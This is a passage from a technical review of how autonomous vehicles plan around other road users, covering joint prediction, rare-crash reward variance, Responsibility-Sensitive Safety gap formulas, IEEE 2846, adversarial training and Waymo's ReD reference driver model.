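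$$J(f^R)=\int c(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n)\;p(f^1,\dots,f^n\mid z)\;df^1\cdots df^n$$

With perfect forecasts, all the probability falls on the paths people will actually take, $\bar f^1,\dots,\bar f^n$, and the cost becomes $c(f^R,\bar f^1,\dots,\bar f^n)$. The robot still has to fit into whatever space those paths leave. As more people share the same floor, the cost of even the best path rises, and uncertainty raises it further. In this calculation, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor even if they would move apart for the robot.

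The mistake is that $p$, the prediction of how others will move, does not depend on the robot's path, so the model predicts that nobody will make room for it. The same problem arises when a driver merges from a ramp onto a main road where cars drive 30 m apart. If the driver needs a 40 m gap and assumes that nobody will adjust, knowing exactly where every car will be does not help.

One remedy is to predict people's paths given the robot's path, $p(f\mid z,f^R)$, assuming that people will give way to whatever the robot does. Trautman rejects this because it treats the crowd as if the robot controlled it, which would make the robot "overaggressive". The same objection can be made to leader-follower planning for cars.

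Trautman's own remedy is joint prediction, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

$$p(f^R,f\mid z)\;\propto\;\prod_i p(f^i\mid z^i)\;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

The first product contains the separate forecasts, including one for the robot. The remaining factors lower the probability of any combination of paths in which two come close. Here $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ at time $\tau$. With α = 0.99, a moment when two paths touch multiplies the probability by 0.01. The factor is 0.40 when they are a distance $h$ apart and 0.99 at $3h$. In the most likely combination, everyone typically bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own path in that combination. If someone doesn't make room, new observations of that person outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

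Trautman tested several robot planners in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at busy times. The best version of joint prediction, which also allowed for people having several possible destinations, did about as well as human remote operators when there was nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its attempts to keep out of everyone's way could be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

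Joint prediction is harder to rely on in a car than in a robot moving at walking pace. The robot can get close to someone before detecting that they won't move, but a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so it has to detect this much sooner. The formula also doesn't account for priority, whereas drivers on a main road usually expect the driver joining from a ramp to do most of the adjusting.

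*L2B* (2020) reports that navigation policies trained by deep reinforcement learning can also freeze in heavy crowds, and proposes letting the robot address pedestrians to clear a path. Self-play is closer to joint prediction because every car learns to adjust to the others. But the cars learn how much each should adjust by driving with copies of themselves, and people may expect something different.

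### Crashes too rare to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that maximizing expected reward would be a poor way to prevent rare crashes, even if simulated drivers behaved exactly like people.

Suppose a drive without a crash scores between −1 and 1. An assertive policy completes two more merges per hundred drives than a cautious one, each worth 1 point, but crashes once in a million drives. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the crashes lower its average score by 0.01 per drive, while the extra merges raise it by 0.02, so training favors the assertive policy. With a penalty of ten million, the crashes lower its average score by 10 per drive, and the cautious policy easily scores higher.

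But the larger penalty makes the average very hard to measure. If $p$ is the probability of a crash and $r$ the penalty, the variance of the reward is approximately

$$p\,r^2 = 10^{-6}\times(10^7)^2 = 10^8$$

The standard deviation of the reward is 10,000, although almost every drive scores between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward with a standard error of 1 would take 100 million drives.

In a batch of 10,000 drives, there is a 99% chance that no crash occurs. The update then doesn't reflect the crash penalty, so it pushes the policy toward assertive driving. When a crash does occur, it lowers the batch's average reward by about 1,000, and the update pushes the policy away from everything it did on that drive, including what it did well. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the usual way to reduce noise, doesn't solve this, because the baseline estimate is subject to the same variance.

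Fast simulation has made it easier than it was in 2016 to run enough drives to encounter rare crashes. GIGAFLOW's trillion steps amount to four billion drives of 250 steps each, so a crash that happens once in a million drives would occur about 4,000 times. But the outcome of those rare cases depends on how the simulated drivers behave, and recordings of real driving contain few examples to check that behavior against.

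Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for the next. Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator gives the right crash rate for the current policy, to within one in a billion. They then update the policy, and once in every hundred million drives the new version causes a crash by doing something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may have no model of that confusion, because the old policy never caused it. This problem applies to both fixed and learning traffic, and it can recur throughout training because every update produces a new policy.

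Road testing is an impractical way to verify very low fatality rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### Learned preferences and fixed constraints

The 2016 paper's solution was to stop relying on the reward to ensure safety. A learned policy chooses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call Desires: a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for every nearby car. The label specifies whether the ego vehicle should give way to that car, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path.

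A separate planner, which does not learn, turns the Desires into a path for the next second. It searches for the path that fits them best, but rules out any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

At the merge, the policy might label the main-road car as one to go ahead of. The planner then favors paths that reach the crossing point at least half a second before that car. If all of those paths would come too close to the car, the planner has to choose another that fits the Desires less well. The policy can also set the lane marking as the ego vehicle's target position, which lets the vehicle push for a gap without yet taking it.

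With this split, the reward can deal mainly with comfort and progress, and it no longer needs a penalty of ten million. The constraints also stay the same whatever traffic the policy trained with, so they can block some of the bad behavior it learned in that traffic.

The planner never breaks its "hard" constraints, but the car can still crash because those constraints depend on predictions of where other cars will go. If the planner wrongly predicts that a driver will brake and make room, a dangerous cut-in can satisfy every constraint. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed the system handling a double merge in simulation, but they used proprietary software and described the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

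### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In their 2017 paper, the same three researchers, then at the driving-technology company Mobileye, replaced predictions of what other drivers will do with limits on what they might do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

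For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The formula assumes the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may speed up at $a_{\text{accel}}$ throughout the response time, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops.

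Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum braking is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least

$$10+0.4+57.8-25\approx 43 \text{ m}$$

This is a time gap of about 2.2 seconds. For comparison, an IDM driver with the constants used earlier has a desired gap of 32 m when following at the same speed.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to produce a computer-checked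 proof of safety for motion along the road, and translated the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

The calculation remains manageable in heavy traffic. The ego vehicle calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest, so each extra car adds one more limit to calculate. In Fisac and colleagues' game-theoretic planner, a third driver would have made the grid thousands of times larger.

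The guarantee holds only if cars stay within the assumed limits. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started exactly 43 m behind and did only the minimum required would hit it at almost 5 m/s. Raising the assumed maximum makes it less likely that a car will exceed it, but lengthens the gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the gap must allow for an instant stop and grows to 68 m. If cars are 4.5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s would then carry about 990 cars an hour, compared with 1,510 at the 43 m gap.

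RSS lets the ego vehicle count on reasonable reactions from other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a stricter rule that would allow lane changes only when other drivers could carry on as they were, but reject it because the car would block traffic, which is another case of the freezing problem. If RSS applies the same formula to the car behind during a lane change, it would rule out both of the earlier cut-ins in front of an IDM car. With the ego vehicle at 10 m/s and the IDM car at 15 m/s, the gap would have to be about 36 m, but it was 30 m in one case and 10 m in the other. With a response time of one second for the driver behind, the gap would have to be 51 m.

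The limits set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) restrain a policy that has learned to rely on other cars braking, but they cannot protect it from a driver who looks away for three seconds. They also don't predict whether a particular driver will let the ego vehicle in. That prediction has to come from a learned policy or a driver model, so engineers still have to choose the training traffic well even if RSS checks every action.

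The goal of RSS is that the ego vehicle never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not guarantee that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop all of them from hitting it.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Someone has to decide what drivers and pedestrians might reasonably do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering association's working group on the subject, illustrates this with a driver approaching a pedestrian. In its example, the pedestrian could physically jump into the road at any moment, and the question is whether the driver should plan for this or rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

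The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behavior that a safety model must consider in each of a set of driving scenarios. It applies whatever technology the car uses, so a developer could meet it with RSS or another model. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026) lists an amendment for May 2026 that covers additional scenarios and road users.

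The standard does not specify every value. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* gives developers ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and validate them. For example, the assumed limit on a pedestrian's sideways speed might change when the pedestrian turns toward the road.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses similar language. It forbids an active system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its benchmark for what is preventable is a competent and careful human driver.

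Foreseeable behavior includes rare events, such as a driver braking hard for no visible reason, and a following car should leave room for them. An assumed limit on other drivers' behavior is also less sensitive to changing habits than a forecast is. If the share of drivers who yield at a ramp falls from 95% to 85%, a policy that relied on the old figure starts losing reward. A limit on how hard drivers brake or accelerate may remain correct, because it depends only on the extremes. But if people start cutting in more closely because they know that automated cars will stop, developers will have to revise the limits too.

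### Training against the worst allowed driver

Designers can also build such limits into training, by making the simulated traffic as difficult as they permit. In this adversarial training, the ego vehicle looks for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

Ordinary training averages over typical drivers, so dangerous encounters are rare. An adversary seeks them out by choosing among the behaviors that designers allow for other road users, so training takes far fewer drives to produce an informative crash.

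The main objection to worst-case training is that it makes a car too cautious. At the merge, an adversary that may do anything will never yield, so the best policy is to wait forever. If designers limit the adversary so that at least 93% of drivers yield, going is worth 0.23 in the worst case, and the policy merges. If the minimum is 90%, going is worth −0.10, and the policy waits. An adversary that can always ram the ego vehicle is useless for training, because every policy fails, which leaves no way to rank them.

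Mixing a few hostile drivers into ordinary traffic is gentler, but what the policy learns depends on the proportion. Suppose ordinary drivers yield 95% of the time and hostile ones never do. Going is worth 0.24 when 2% of drivers are hostile. At 5%, its value falls to −0.07, and the policy learns to wait. If hostile drivers are much rarer on real roads than in training, that policy will be more cautious than necessary.

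Designers could correct for this by giving rare events their true weight in the reward. Suppose an adversary makes crashes a thousand times more common, so that they happen in one drive per thousand. If each crash then counts for a thousandth as much, the average reward stays the same, but the variance falls from 100 million to about

$$10^{-3}\times(10^4)^2=10^5$$

This makes learning easier without making the policy too cautious. But designers must know how often real people do what the adversary does, and they seldom have good data on that.

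Recent self-play projects have mostly used scripted or random hazards, which are milder than an adversary that learns to cause crashes, and their results are mixed. GIGAFLOW's training included drivers that brake for no reason. This may explain part of its success among IDM cars, but nobody has isolated the effect. TerraZero, which trained with generated hazards, lost most of its points on InterPlan's larger set through slow progress. Critics of worst-case training would expect this, although slow progress can have other causes.

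Training among cars that never make room for the ego vehicle does not necessarily make a policy timid. Fu and colleagues trained policies among replayed cars, which behave this way, and the policies still drove much further than the human drivers had. But replayed cars are not trained to exploit the ego vehicle's weaknesses, so this is only indirect evidence about whether adversarial training makes policies timid.

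### Waymo's reference driver

A realistic model of how people respond to danger would help designers judge which collisions a car should have prevented. In June, Waymo (2026) announced such a model, called ReD, for "Reference Driver". ReD simulates how a careful and competent person would try to avoid a crash, and Waymo uses it as a benchmark for its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver. The announcement does not describe ReD as traffic for training a policy, so it is not evidence of which kind of training traffic Waymo prefers.

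*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD, a collaboration between Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The simulated driver generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those that follow traffic norms. It accumulates "surprise" as its current plan looks worse, and makes a new plan when the total passes a threshold. It weighs avoiding a collision against keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking or steering too sharply.

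Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data for three emergencies: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning right into the driver's path without yielding. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two, then kept those settings for the right-turn scenario, where the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'. This is good evidence that the model generalizes, though only to one more scenario with a single other vehicle.

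The model also crashes in situations where people do. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, straight toward the driver, the model collided in 82% of runs, and most human participants collided too. A benchmark based on the model would be easy to beat in that situation, so a car that only matched it would not be safe. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%, so people may collide partly because they can consider so few options in time.

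ReD is not yet much help with negotiating a merge, because the published model assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver. Waymo suggests that the framework could extend to interactions between road users. If it does, designers could use the modeled drivers as traffic that reacts at a human pace. In one simulated run, the model started braking 1.4 seconds after the car ahead did, whereas an IDM car reacts immediately. With that delay, the cut-in described earlier, with a 10 m gap, would leave about 3 m between the cars instead of more than 8 m, so a policy would have much less incentive to learn to force its way in.

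Safety also depends on how much bad behavior a car plans for. When Schumann and colleagues removed the assumption that others tend to follow traffic norms, the model avoided nearly every crash in the right-turn scenario, because it no longer predicted that the turning car would yield. It did worse when an oncoming car drifted only slightly into its lane. In ordinary traffic it became unrealistically cautious, since it had to plan for everything the other car could physically do.
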